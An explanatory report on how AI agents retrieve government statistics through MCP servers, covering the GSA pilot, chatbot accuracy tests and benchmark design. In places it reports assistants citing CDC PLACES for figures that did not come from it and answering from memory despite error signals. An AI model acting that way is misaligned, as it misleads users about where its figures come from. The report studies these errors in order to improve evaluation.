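# Evaluating AI agents that query government data APIs: retrieval errors, tool failures and the tracing of reported figures

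## What happens when an AI assistant looks up a government statistic?

Government agencies publish much of their statistical and spending data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program request data by sending a structured query. In 2025 and 2026, several agencies began opening these services to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a person asks a question in ordinary language, the language model behind the assistant writes a request for the figure, software sends the request to the agency, and the model turns the reply into a sentence. An assistant that uses outside software in this way is an AI agent.

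To evaluate an AI agent that looks up government statistics, an evaluator needs to know the steps behind each answer as well as whether it matches the official figure. The agent can state the right figure from memory or by luck, without having retrieved it. It can also retrieve a genuine figure that answers a different question.

### One question, from the user to the answer

In July 2025, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini what percentage of Wayne County, Michigan residents experienced food insecurity in 2022. This was part of a pilot study at the US General Services Administration (GSA), described in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*. They asked for both the raw and age-adjusted figures. The correct answers are 19.4% raw and 20.3% age-adjusted.

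Both figures come from PLACES, a dataset in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates health measures for US counties and smaller areas. CDC fits a statistical model to a health survey and census data, then applies the result to each area's population, rather than counting food-insecure people in each county. CDC's *Health-Related Social Needs* defines the measure as the share of adults who reported that the food they bought always, usually or sometimes did not last and that they had no money for more. The raw (or "crude") figure is that share in the county's actual population. The age-adjusted figure corrects for the county's age profile, because places with much older populations may have deceptively high crude rates of illness, according to PolicyMap's *CDC*.

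A language model produces text and cannot contact CDC by itself. It can write a tool call, a structured request to an outside function, which software then executes. The common format for these calls is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released in November 2024 and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot have since adopted. An MCP server is a program that gives the assistant a list of tools with descriptions and turns calls to them into API queries. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model, rather than the user, chooses which tool to call and when.

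The GSA team built such a server for PLACES. Its example tool is named "get_cdc_places_data" and has a one-line description of what it fetches. The model matches the question to that description and fills in the required year, measure code and geographic level. The call below is a shortened illustration in the format of Model Context Protocol (2025), with placeholders for the exact parameter names and the measure code.

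```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_cdc_places_data",
    "arguments": {
      "year": "2022",
      "measure": "FOODINSECU",
      "level": "county",
      "state": "MI",
      "county": "Wayne"
    }
  }
}
```

The server converts this into an API query, in effect a filter on CDC's table. With the column names of CDC's *PLACES* (2024) and the same stand-in code, the filter would read:

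```
year=2022 & stateabbr=MI & locationname=Wayne & measureid=FOODINSECU
```

CDC's service finds the matching rows and sends them to the server, which wraps them in a reply to the assistant (again an illustration, with most columns left out):

```json
{
  "result": {
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "2022, MI, Wayne, CrdPrv, 19.4, %\n2022, MI, Wayne, AgeAdjPrv, 20.3, %"
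      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The line with "isError" belongs to the response envelope, which shows whether the call succeeded. The two rows of data are the payload. "CrdPrv" and "AgeAdjPrv" are CDC's codes for crude and age-adjusted prevalence, and the model has to interpret them correctly to tell the two numbers apart. It then writes the only part most users will read, something like, "According to CDC PLACES, 19.4% of adults in Wayne County, Michigan, experienced food insecurity in 2022 (20.3% after age adjustment)."

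### Failures with and without a signal

Calls can fail for ordinary reasons, such as rate limits. Public APIs commonly cap how many requests a program may send in a given time, and MCPBundles' *CDC PLACES*, a vendor's guide to the dataset, notes that PLACES raises the cap for programs that identify themselves with a token. CDC's service would refuse a query above the cap with an error status. A well-built server passes the refusal on, which under Model Context Protocol's *Errors* means returning a result marked "isError: true". The model reads this result as it would read data. This is a signalled failure, meaning that the envelope reports it. The agent can wait and try again, or tell the user that it could not obtain the figure. Even with this information, it may ignore the message and answer from memory.

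In an unsignalled failure, the envelope reports success but the payload is missing, cut off, stale or corrupted. The row limit of the PLACES API can easily cause such a failure. According to MCPBundles, the API returns 1,000 rows unless the query specifies more. Michigan has 83 counties and PLACES has 40 measures, so with a crude and an age-adjusted version of each measure, the state's full county table would have about 6,600 rows. A carelessly written server might request the whole state in alphabetical order by county and leave the model to find the right one. It would receive only the first 1,000 rows, which end partway through the thirteenth county, Calhoun, so data for Wayne, the eighty-second, would be missing.

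The API would still return a success status, because it executed the query as written. The model would receive a long, well-formed table of genuine CDC figures without the one it needed, and nothing in the envelope would indicate a problem. The omission would be even harder to notice if the user had asked which Michigan county has the highest rate, because the agent could have reported the highest rate among the thirteen counties returned, with no apparent gap.

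The server's developer largely controls which kind of failure the model meets. If the server's code catches the CDC's refusal and returns an empty table marked "isError: false", it turns a signalled failure into an unsignalled one before the model receives anything. Missing data can also be mistaken for real values. *FRED MCP Connector*, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' guide to a service for economic statistics, warns that a "." in place of an observation means the value is missing, not zero.

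### Where the figure can go wrong

An error can occur at three points: when the agent retrieves the data, when it has to keep to what it retrieved, and when it reports to the user.

Retrieval goes wrong when the agent selects the wrong tool or fills in the wrong parameters, and also when the call is correct but the underlying data have changed. The Wayne County figure illustrates the second case. The 2022 survey results are in the 2024 PLACES release, and the GSA team's test prompts pointed to the county table under the identifier swc5-untb. CDC's record for that identifier in the federal data catalogue dates from December 2020 but carries the title of the 2024 release, so successive editions appear to have used the same identifier. A listing by the data aggregator Baselight now gives that identifier for CDC's *PLACES* (2025). In that newer release, according to CDC's *Current Release Notes*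 (2025), 35 measures use 2023 survey data, and food insecurity is not among the five that CDC carried over from 2022. CDC republished the 2024 release in December 2025 under a separate identifier.

A query that returned 19.4% in the summer of 2025 would therefore probably find no 2022 row at the old address today. A query without a year filter would be worse, because it would return a valid figure for 2023. An evaluator who records a correct answer also has to record which edition of the statistic it came from, which statisticians call its vintage.

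An AI assistant can retrieve the right row and still report the wrong number. That number may come from a neighbouring row, a web page it opened earlier, its training data or a faulty calculation. This error is much more likely in comparisons across counties and years, which take many API calls, than in a question that takes only one.

An assistant can report the right number but describe it incorrectly. It might present 20.3% as the raw rate, or the 2022 rate as the current one. The test question asks about "residents", but the measure covers only adults, so an answer that repeats the user's word wrongly applies the figure to children as well. Mendoza and colleagues recommend that anyone who validates a server check each stage separately, from the choice of tool and its parameters to the accuracy of the returned data and the model's interpretation of them.

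Users are badly placed to catch these errors because they look up statistics they don't know, and the wrong figures are seldom absurd. Feeding America West Michigan's *1 in 7 People in West Michigan and the Upper Peninsula* (2024) gives a 2022 food insecurity rate of 14.2% for the whole of Michigan and 13.6% for the charity's service area. An assistant that gave 14.2% for Wayne County would be quoting a real figure for the right state and year, from an organisation that specialises in the subject. But the figure would be for a different place, from a different source, and about five percentage points too low. The user could not tell this from the sentence itself, because a wrong percentage with one decimal place looks as precise as a right one.

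A citation may not help much either. Mendoza and colleagues found that assistants without a data connection often cited PLACES for figures that did not come from it. They call this effect "a veneer of authority" because a user who checks the sources sees a link to the PLACES website and trusts the number. The link shows only the claimed source. The record of the agent's calls and their outputs can show whether the figure came from there, but the user rarely inspects it.

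### Who offers such access

Much of the US work on these connections followed a short paper of May 2025 from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, whose members come from the federal statistical agencies and other departments. In *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data*, Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) argued that agencies should go beyond the "machine-readable" formats that the law already requires and make their data "machine-understandable". For example, a program can read the 19.4 in the Wayne County reply, but an AI model can't use it properly without the information that it is a percentage of adults, a crude rate, a model estimate and a figure for 2022. Hoppe and colleagues wanted agencies to supply such context with each query.

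It proposed a series of experiments in which agencies would first ask existing chatbots test questions, for instance about unemployment or population, and record the sources and errors. They would then add fuller descriptions, units and update times to one or two valuable data products, try using MCP to connect chatbots to the data, and share the results. The GSA pilot responded to this proposal, and in its mid-2025 tests, connecting chatbots to the data greatly improved accuracy.

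Several public bodies now run or publish MCP servers. The US Census Bureau has put one on GitHub, though in early 2026 it did not yet cover all of the bureau's data, according to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*. Luke Keller, the bureau's chief innovation officer, compared MCP to a "switchboard operator" and cautioned that it was "one of many answers". He also said that much of the bureau's data had always reached the public through indirect sources, a problem that language models amplify. The Government Publishing Office announced a server for congressional documents and federal statutes in January 2026. India's statistics office also offers a connection.

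The newest connector is for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. FRED Blog's *Connect your AI assistant to FRED* (2026) announced it on October 4. Its five tools search for a data series, fetch its description, retrieve its values, produce a download link and draw a graph. The "reliable answers" promised in the post still depend partly on the assistant's choices. When a user asks about inflation, the assistant selects the series, and it must distinguish a price index from an inflation rate. FRED's search results list units, frequency and seasonal adjustment to help with that choice. Its replies also include the as-of date of the data, because agencies revise their figures and the same observation can change between retrievals.

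Private organisations also provide access to public data. Google introduced an MCP server for Data Commons, its public-data service, in September 2025. Users initially had to run it on their own machines, but in February 2026 Moscoe (2026) announced a free hosted version in *Access public data insights faster*. By then, independent programmers had written servers for Census and federal spending data without the agencies' involvement. Mendoza and colleagues warn that such versions risk building in errors and leaving out context that the agency's own staff would know. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that an agency wrote a tool just because the tool's description names the agency.

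The one striking usage figure comes from France, where the government's digital directorate, DINUM, is testing an MCP server for data.gouv.fr, the national open-data portal. An assistant can use the server to search for datasets, read their descriptions and query some of the files. In a talk on September 22, 2026, reported in Alliancy's *Avec MCP, la DINUM branche data.gouv sur les agents IA*, Cécile Le Guen, a senior data official at DINUM, said the server received 21 million requests in its first month. The number of users can't be inferred from this figure, because one question can trigger several requests. DINUM hopes the connection will reduce invented answers about public data, but Alliancy notes that the protocol makes the source reliable and leaves the interpretation to the model. Le Guen's team is collecting users' feedback and working to make its audits public, though she said that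 auditing the results of an MCP server is "very difficult".

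## How often do assistants report the right official figure, with and without a data connection?

In the GSA pilot, assistants nearly always reported the right figure when they had a data connection that covered the question, and almost never did without a connection. Mendoza and colleagues ran the tests in three rounds between July 24 and August 1, 2025, and published the results in May 2026.

The two datasets differ greatly in difficulty. PLACES consists of flat tables on a platform that many US agencies share. USAspending, the Treasury's public record of federal contracts, grants and loans, draws on more than 400 government sources. Its API has over a hundred endpoints, which are separate addresses that each answer one kind of query.

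For each dataset, the team wrote three kinds of question. Retrieval questions ask for a number, like the one about food insecurity in Wayne County. Methodology questions ask how the dataset works, such as how PLACES defines short sleep (under seven hours a day on average). Interpretation questions require both data and reasoning. One asks whether Brooks County or Cameron County had the higher diabetes rate in 2022, and the expected answer is that the confidence intervals are too wide to tell. The PLACES panel had six questions of each kind, and the USAspending panel had six on retrieval, seven on methodology and nine on interpretation. The team graded each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer.

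### Asking without a connection

In the first round, the team put all 40 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4.1) and Gemini (running 2.5 Flash), asking each question ten times, each time in a new chat. ChatGPT answered 5% of the retrieval trials correctly and Gemini answered none correctly.

On PLACES, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer in 73% of retrieval trials, usually because it confused the year of a release with the year of its data, while Gemini declined to answer in 63%. Gemini's behaviour is much safer for a user, although the two assistants score almost the same when only correct answers are counted. On USAspending, both assistants often declined and told the user how to look up the figure.

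The assistants did far better on methodology questions. ChatGPT got 93% of them right on PLACES and Gemini 88%, and both scored 100% on USAspending. Mendoza and colleagues suggest that, because the documentation is ordinary text, it was in the models' training data or they could find it through a web search. The figures are harder to reach. Both websites load their data with JavaScript, which runs in the browser after the page opens, and the team believes that the assistants' web tools don't run it. On the interpretation questions, ChatGPT typically gave wrong answers about PLACES and Gemini typically declined to answer, while neither gave a substantive answer about USAspending.

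An agent that operates a real browser can get past the JavaScript problem. When the team tried one on a USAspending question, it loaded the pages but set the wrong filters, and after more than 16 minutes it returned a wrong answer. With an MCP server, the model got the right answer in about a minute. This was one question put to a mid-2025 system, so it is weak evidence of how often browsing agents fail, but it does show that an agent can load the pages and still get the answer wrong.

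### Supplying the data

The models might have scored low because they could not obtain the data or because they misread what they obtained. The second round, which tested only ChatGPT with six retrieval questions per dataset, was designed to distinguish between these causes.

The team wrote each question in seven versions. Three did not name the dataset: a bare question, one that also asked for sources, and one that asked ChatGPT to justify its choice of sources. A fourth named the dataset. Two more asked for an API query instead of an answer, one without documentation and one with a link to it. The last included the API's response in the prompt, so ChatGPT only had to find the answer in it.

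Naming the dataset did not help. ChatGPT often used third-party websites instead, including news articles with outdated spending figures. When the team asked it for API queries, only 17% were valid. For PLACES, it sometimes identified the right endpoint but almost always got parameters wrong or left some out. Most of its USAspending queries needed only small changes, but a nearly correct query can still fail or return the wrong data.

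With the response pasted in, ChatGPT found the correct value every time, or "nearly 100%" of the time according to the executive summary. The reasoning behind this test is easiest to see as a product:

```
P(correct answer) = P(right data obtained) × P(right reading, given the right data)
```

Pasting in the response sets the first factor to 1, so any remaining errors must be reading errors. There were hardly any, so the second factor is also close to 1, and the poor results in the other versions must come mostly from the first factor. Mendoza and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck.

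This is convincing for simple lookups, but the condition tested a narrow kind of reading. The sample response in the report's appendix opens with the 2022 record for Wayne County, Michigan. Whoever prepared it had already chosen the year, place and dataset. The model did not have to pick one row from a table of thousands, notice that a row was missing or compare several results. The team also left out the interpretation questions, so "interpretation" in this conclusion means reading a value from a short, relevant response. The 100% is based on only twelve prompts, six for each of two datasets.

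### Adding an MCP server

For the third round, the team built an MCP server for each dataset and switched to Claude Sonnet 4, which they describe as the only model that supported such connections at the time. They asked Claude the same questions with and without the server.

The team wrote ten questions to test the PLACES server. Four asked for a single value, such as the share of adults with a mobility disability in one ZIP code in 2021. Three compared a few values. The other three covered a whole region, such as which county in Arkansas had the highest rate of dental visits in 2022 (Benton, at 62.8%). Without the server, Claude answered none of the questions and explained how to find the data instead. With it, Claude answered all ten correctly in every trial, using the right year and area and distinguishing crude rates from age-adjusted ones.

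USAspending took more work. The team implemented twelve endpoints, which covered 19 of the 22 original questions. Without the server, Claude failed on 15 of the 22, mostly saying that it could not retrieve the data. With the server, it answered 17 of the 19 covered questions correctly (89.5%) and gave one partially correct answer. The remaining question asked which congressional districts received the most money, and the endpoint for this data was down during the test.

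Without the server, Claude still gave some answers that the team marked correct, including one on how spending on contracts, grants and direct payments had changed over a decade. The question began with "According to USAspending", but Claude had combined material from the Congressional Budget Office, the Government Accountability Office and private organisations instead. Its answer would have been useful to someone who needed the general trend, but the grade shows only that the answer agreed with USAspending.

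### Questions the server did not cover

The team had not implemented the endpoints needed to answer three questions: how much the Department of Education had committed to direct payments for individuals in fiscal year 2020, whether the top five recipients in New York or California had received more in 2022, and how disaster-related spending had changed between 2020 and 2023.

The server did not improve accuracy on these questions and sometimes made the outcome worse, because Claude used tools that did not fit the question and gave a wrong answer where it had previously given none. The pilot's report does not describe the individual wrong answers, but the Education question illustrates how one could arise. One of the server's endpoints lists the offices within a department and the amount each has committed in a year. Adding these amounts would give a real USAspending total for the right department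 and year, but it would include every type of spending.

Mendoza and colleagues also noticed that the models generally declined questions less often when they had the servers. In early trials without a server, ChatGPT declined 22% of retrieval questions and Gemini 80%. With the servers, Claude declined only 3.4%. These figures compare different models, but Claude had also declined every PLACES question without the server. The change in Claude was mostly an improvement, because it now answered correctly, but it made the results worse on questions the servers did not cover.

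The team attributes the poor results to the unfinished server. A fuller one would have covered the three questions but would not remove the problem, because users will always ask for things that a dataset does not hold. The team also advises against creating a tool for every endpoint, since too many tools make it harder for the model to choose. It suggests instructing the model to decline questions outside a tool's scope, or having the server explain its limits, but says both ideas still need research.

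The three uncovered questions also affect the headline score. If Claude got none of them right, its score on the full USAspending panel would be 17 out of 22, or 77%. Users of a partial server may see accuracy closer to this, because they do not know which questions the server covers.

### How much of the improvement came from the server?

The strongest comparison is within the third round, where the model and questions stayed the same and only the server changed. On PLACES, Claude went from answering nothing to answering everything correctly, which is very hard to explain without the server.

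Comparisons between rounds are weaker. The first round used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the third used Claude Sonnet 4, so a rise from 5% to 100% may reflect differences between the models as well as the effect of the connection. The PLACES questions also changed. The Wayne County question, for example, was in the first two panels but not the third. The new panel was arguably harder in places, with questions about averages across census tracts and an interquartile range for all of Vermont, but the team wrote it partly to test the comparison tools they had just built. They wrote the USAspending questions before building that server, but knew the questions when choosing which endpoints to include. A fairer test of either server would use questions from people who had not seen its tools.

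Several different baseline figures appear in the pilot's report, and they measure different things. Simple arithmetic helps to identify most of them.

| Figure | How Mendoza and colleagues describe it | What it appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 0% | ChatGPT and Gemini, ten trials per question | For ChatGPT, 3 correct answers in 60 PLACES trials |
| 2.1% and 0% | Both models on PLACES and USAspending retrieval | Unclear: of 120 PLACES trials, 2 correct would be 1.7% and 3 would be 2.5% |
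| 4.2% | ChatGPT after prompt engineering | 1 correct answer in 24 prompts |
| 18% | Accuracy before the MCP servers | The average of 0% on PLACES and 7 out of 19 on USAspending |

The text describes the 4.2% as a boost to ChatGPT's performance, although it is lower than the 5% baseline. With so few correct answers, the difference is not evidence of either improvement or decline.

The 18% matters more because the pilot's main claim is a rise from 18% to 95%. The 95% matches the average of 100% on PLACES and 89.5% on USAspending, which gives ten questions the same weight as nineteen. Pooling all 29 covered questions would give 93%. More importantly, seven of the 19 USAspending questions are about methodology, such as what an award is. Models could already answer such questions without a server, so including them raises both the baseline and the final score. Mendoza and colleagues once call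 the 95% "data retrieval accuracy", although the average includes these questions. Without them, Claude's USAspending score with the server would be 10 or 11 out of 12, depending on which question received the partially correct answer.

Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) made the claim even less accurate in the public announcement, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*, where they wrote that the servers improved retrieval accuracy "by 95%". Accuracy rose from 18% to 95%, an increase of 77 percentage points, or roughly fivefold.

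The number of trials is also uncertain. The team gives ten trials per prompt for the third round in the methods section, but five in the caption to the PLACES results. The USAspending results seem to be based on one graded answer per question, since the team mentions a single incorrect response and a single partially correct one. The 3.4% refusal rate fits that reading, as it equals one refusal among 29 covered questions. But it is unclear which answer was the refusal. It may have been the one to the question about congressional districts, which the team elsewhere counts as incorrect, so Claude could have either reported the problem honestly or given a wrong figure when the endpoint was down.

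The answer key also has problems. One interpretation question from the first round asks which Florida county has the most adults with depression. The key gives Bradford, with 5,110 adults, and Putnam, with 14,934 after age adjustment. Both numbers are far too low to be the highest in Florida. Another answer in the same key puts the number of adults with asthma in Miami-Dade County at 193,043, or 9.0%, which implies about 2.1 million adults. If only 1% of them had depression, Miami-Dade would have more cases than Putnam. The key seems to give the counties with the highest rates instead of the highest numbers, so an assistant that correctly named a large county would have been marked wrong.

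This error is very unlikely to have changed the results, because the models rarely answered any interpretation question correctly in that round, but it shows how easily an evaluator can make the same kind of mistake as the assistant. Another question asks which states had the largest yearly increase in disaster spending. Its expected answer includes the sentence "There is not an easy way to answer this question", and it was among the 19 questions that the server supposedly covered. Two graders could reasonably disagree about whether a specific answer to it is correct.

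None of these flaws comes close to explaining the gap in the third round, but they make 95% a poor estimate of how an agent would perform on other questions, with another server or when more endpoints are down. The baseline is also dated. Without a server, a newer model might write valid API queries far more often than GPT-4.1 did in July 2025, which would leave less for the server to improve.

### Growth rates from general-purpose chatbots

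Two tests on economic statistics support the pilot's finding about assistants without a data connection. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) concluded in *StatGPT*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, that chatbots "frequently provide dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures".

An experiment quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist tested whether ChatGPT and other AI tools could produce a table of economic growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The same prompt was entered ten times in one conversation, ten times in separate conversations, and five times in a conversation to which the publication had been uploaded. The blog gives ChatGPT's accuracy as 34% in the single conversation, 17% in separate conversations and 14% with the publication uploaded. It does not name the ChatGPT version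 or the date of the test, so these rates cannot be compared directly with those of the GSA pilot.

The percentages probably count individual growth rates, because scoring ten complete tables could only give multiples of 10%, and scoring five could only give multiples of 20%. A table for seven countries and eight years has 56 entries, so 34% would mean that about 19 entries were right on average, and 17% would mean that nine or ten were. A partly correct table is arguably more harmful than a completely wrong one, because a user who checks a few entries might happen to pick correct ones.

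The higher rate in the single conversation calls for some caution because the ten answers were not independent. The model could see its earlier tables and may have repeated or adjusted them. Separate conversations are closer to what happens when a user asks once.

The 14% with the publication uploaded is consistent with the GSA pilot, in which ChatGPT read supplied data almost perfectly, because the two teams supplied different things. The GSA testers pasted in the response to a query that matched the question. The IMF researchers gave the model a long publication, so it still had to do much of the retrieval itself, finding the right table and matching each value to a country and year. With only five prompts, the drop from 17% to 14% is no evidence that the upload made the results worse, but there is also no sign that it helped.

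An earlier IMF example shows how plausible the errors can be. Tebrake's slides, *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (2025), describe a chatbot that gave 117.1 for a debt figure. That number lies between the October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* figures of 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The IMF's solution, StatGPT, uses a language model to write a query for an official API, which supplies the figures.

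The other test comes from the UK. On June 4 and 5, 2025, the data scientists Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked a range of chatbots and search tools for the percentage change in UK gross domestic product (GDP) in each quarter of 1973. They chose such an old year because few websites would have the data. Their results, in the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), include these answers from the online tools:

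| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office for National Statistics (ONS) | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first run | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second run | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | −0.6% |
| Duck.ai (GPT-4o mini) | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% | −0.2% |
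| Google search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | both 3.4% and 5.8% | both 3.7% and 13.2% |

Claude and DuckDuckGo's search assistant both declined to answer. Claude had found the right ONS page but had read the annual figures instead of the quarterly ones. Google's summary was wrong, although the first search result below it was the correct ONS page. Repeating the question was not a reliable way to check an answer. Copilot corrected itself on the second run, Perplexity gave a different answer each time, and ChatGPT refused to answer when asked again on another day. Meta's Llama 3.1, run offline, gave four different sets of figures in four attempts.

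The trial used one question with only a few repeats, so it cannot give an accuracy rate for any of these products. It is more useful for tracing the causes of particular errors. ChatGPT, for example, accurately copied an outdated ONS page, which it cited. ONS had revised the first two quarters by 0.1 percentage points at some time after 2018 but left the old page online. In Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis attributed the errors primarily to old web pages with out-of-date figures. That explains ChatGPT's small error well, but a revision of 0.1 points cannot explain why Perplexity gave 1.7% for a quarter in which the economy grew by 4.9%.

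The Market Research Society published the trial on October 21, 2025, more than four months after the tests, and by then some of the results were out of date. Nellis told Research Live that when he and Furness returned to Google's tools in September, the chatbot and the search summary had begun to give the same figures.

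## How are benchmarks for data-querying agents built?

The GSA pilot and the tests on economic statistics were one-off trials, and some of their results went out of date within months. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so others can repeat the test on newer models. Anyone building one for government data must decide what the agent connects to, what counts as the right answer and which parts of its work to score. These decisions largely determine which errors the score can reveal.

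### Live, recorded or simulated data

The GSA team connected Claude to the agencies' live services. This is the most realistic test, because the agent faces the same outages and row limits as a user, but it is hard to repeat. One USAspending endpoint was down during the pilot, so the same agent might have scored differently a week later. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 54 database questions modelled on what companies ask their data agents. The team left out the companies' questions that needed outside APIs, because live APIs return different results on each call.

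A designer can avoid the problem by recording an API's responses and replaying them to every agent. But the recording covers only the queries the designer expected. If it holds only the response for Wayne County, an agent that requests all Michigan counties to pick out Wayne gets no reply, even though its approach is sensible.

Saving the underlying files solves this because the agent can then analyse them in any way. *CivicBench* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) froze city records so that website changes and data updates would not affect the comparison. However, using saved files removes the API from the test, so the agent never has to write a valid query or notice that the service returned only the first 1,000 rows.

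A simulated API is a program that imitates the real service. It gives the evaluator the most control, and fault-injection testbeds use it to make calls fail on purpose. But it behaves the way its developer expects the real service to, so it may lack the oddities that cause trouble for agents.

### Fixing the right answer when agencies revise their data

The UK growth figures show why an answer key needs a date. If graders required an exact match with the outdated ONS page, they would mark ChatGPT's 5.0% for the first quarter of 1973 right and Gemini's 4.9% wrong. If they used the current page, the marks would be reversed.

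One solution is to use a single edition of the data. For *LongDA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the data files, documentation and official publications of 17 US national surveys, with one fixed year for each. They took the answers from the publications, which the agent cannot open during the test, and checked that the public files were enough to reproduce them. The answers are a strength of the benchmark because the agencies' own experts produced them. But the agent has only one edition of each survey, so the benchmark can't test whether it would have picked the right one. A model may also have seen some of the answers in training, because the publications are public.

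The other solution is to store a method for calculating the answer instead of a fixed number. *OGD4All* (Siebenmann, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on the city of Zurich's open data, attaches a Python script to each answerable question. When the city updates a dataset, an evaluator can run the script again to get a new answer. This would also work with a live API if the evaluator ran the script at the same time as the agent. Rerunning a script would not catch a mistake in it. A script that mixed up rates and numbers, as the GSA answer key for Florida seems to have done, would produce a new wrong answer with every update.

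Designers also have to decide how close an answer must be. Li and colleagues use this rule, with the 5% threshold from their main results:

```
correct if |answer − truth| ≤ max(0.05 × |truth|, 1)
```

For a count of 20,000 people, the rule accepts an error of up to 1,000, which is reasonable when different software rounds differently. For percentages, it can be much too loose. Wayne County's raw food insecurity rate is 19.4%, and 5% of that is 0.97, so the minimum tolerance of one unit applies. The age-adjusted rate of 20.3% would then be accepted as the raw rate. If a question asked for the raw rate as a proportion (0.194), any answer between 0 and 1 would pass. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of models barely changed when they varied the threshold, but as the rule is written, varying the threshold would leave the one-unit minimum in place.

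### Scoring the call: the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used general test of tool calls. The model receives a request and descriptions of one or more functions, and writes the call it would make. A program then parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares the tree with a reference. *APIGen* (2024) lists the main checks: the right function name, all required parameters and the right data types. BFCL has also included a separate test that runs the call to see whether it works.

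For the Wayne County question, the reference would be a call to the PLACES tool with the year 2022, the county and the food insecurity measure. A call would fail if it named a tool that does not exist, or if it left out the year and the year is required. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. *Notation Matters* (2026), which used BFCL in a study of data formats, describes BFCL as the most reproducible of its four benchmarks because it needs no language model as a judge.

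The check covers only the call, though. A model that made the right call but then reported 20.3% as the raw rate would get full marks, while one could fail for requesting every county in Michigan, even if it then correctly picked out Wayne, because its call didn't match the reference. BFCL scores are therefore useful for comparing how precisely models fill in parameters, but they are weak evidence of whether a user gets the right figure.

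BFCL also includes requests that none of the available functions can serve. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, these tasks measure whether a model correctly refrains from calling a function. Claude faced a similar situation with the three USAspending questions that the GSA server did not cover. But a model could pass the BFCL test by making no call and still answer from memory instead of admitting that the figure is unavailable.

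The name of BFCL's "live" category can mislead readers who are looking for tests on real services, because it probably refers to examples contributed by users. The Bielik report describes the category this way and gives its name as "User Contributed (Live)". *Notation Matters*, however, describes it as relying on real public APIs whose responses change, and left it out for that reason.

### Scoring the whole run: MCP-Bench

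*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) connects models to 28 live MCP servers that together offer 250 tools. Its 104 tasks are written as user requests with many requirements. In one, the user wants to plan a week-long camping trip from Denver, with park alerts, weather, driving times and campsites. The task does not name the tools, and the team adds ten irrelevant servers to each task to make choosing tools harder. The agent has up to 20 rounds of calls.

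The right answer to the camping request changes with the weather, so a fixed answer key would not work. Wang and colleagues combine two kinds of score. A program checks what share of the calls named a real tool, had parameters in the required format and ran without error. A language model, o4-mini, then grades the agent on task completion, tool use and planning. The model receives the agent's answer, a summary of its calls and a more detailed version of the task than the agent received. It grades every run five times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the team averages the results.

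GPT-5 scored highest of the 20 models tested in 2025, with 0.749 out of 1. Based on the published component scores, the overall score appears to be an equally weighted average of the program's checks, task completion, tool use and planning.

```
GPT-5:         (0.995 + 0.753 + 0.758 + 0.494) / 4 = 0.750
Llama 3.1 8B:  (0.921 + 0.278 + 0.331 + 0.181) / 4 = 0.428
```

Llama 3.1 8B gets more than half of its MCP-Bench score from writing valid tool calls that run, which nearly every model can do. Fulfilling the user's request counts for half of the task completion part, or an eighth of the total. An agent can therefore improve its score by planning more efficiently without giving more correct answers. The separate grounding grade, which reflects whether evidence from the tools supports the answer, is more relevant to official statistics. GPT-5 scored 0.828 on it and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.295.

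A designer could also score only the final answer. This comes closest to measuring what the user cares about, and it accepts any valid route to the figure. But it also gives the agent credit for figures it remembered or guessed, as when Claude answered a question about USAspending from other sources and the GSA team marked the answer correct. Scoring both the answer and the calls can expose such cases, but only if the evaluator reports the two results separately.

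### Testing search and analysis separately

An agent that works with open data has to find the right dataset and then analyse it. Siebenmann and colleagues score these steps separately. In the search test, the agent looks for relevant datasets among 430 from Zurich. In the analysis test, it receives the correct datasets and writes Python code to answer the question.

GPT-4.1 did best at both tasks, finding 94% of the relevant datasets and correctly answering 98.2% of the questions when it had the right data. A Zurich resident's assistant would have to find the data first, so 98.2% is not the accuracy the resident would get. Multiplying the two rates gives about 92%, but this is only a rough estimate of end-to-end accuracy, because the 94% counts datasets rather than questions and 31% of the answerable questions require at least two datasets.

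An end-to-end test measures the resident's experience directly but does not show which step failed. Evaluators can partly find out by repeating failed questions with the right source supplied, as the GSA team did when it pasted API responses into the prompt. In *CIVI*, a test of agents that search the web for public-service information, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) combined this method with an analysis of the agents' searches. They attribute 72.1% of all failures to retrieval.

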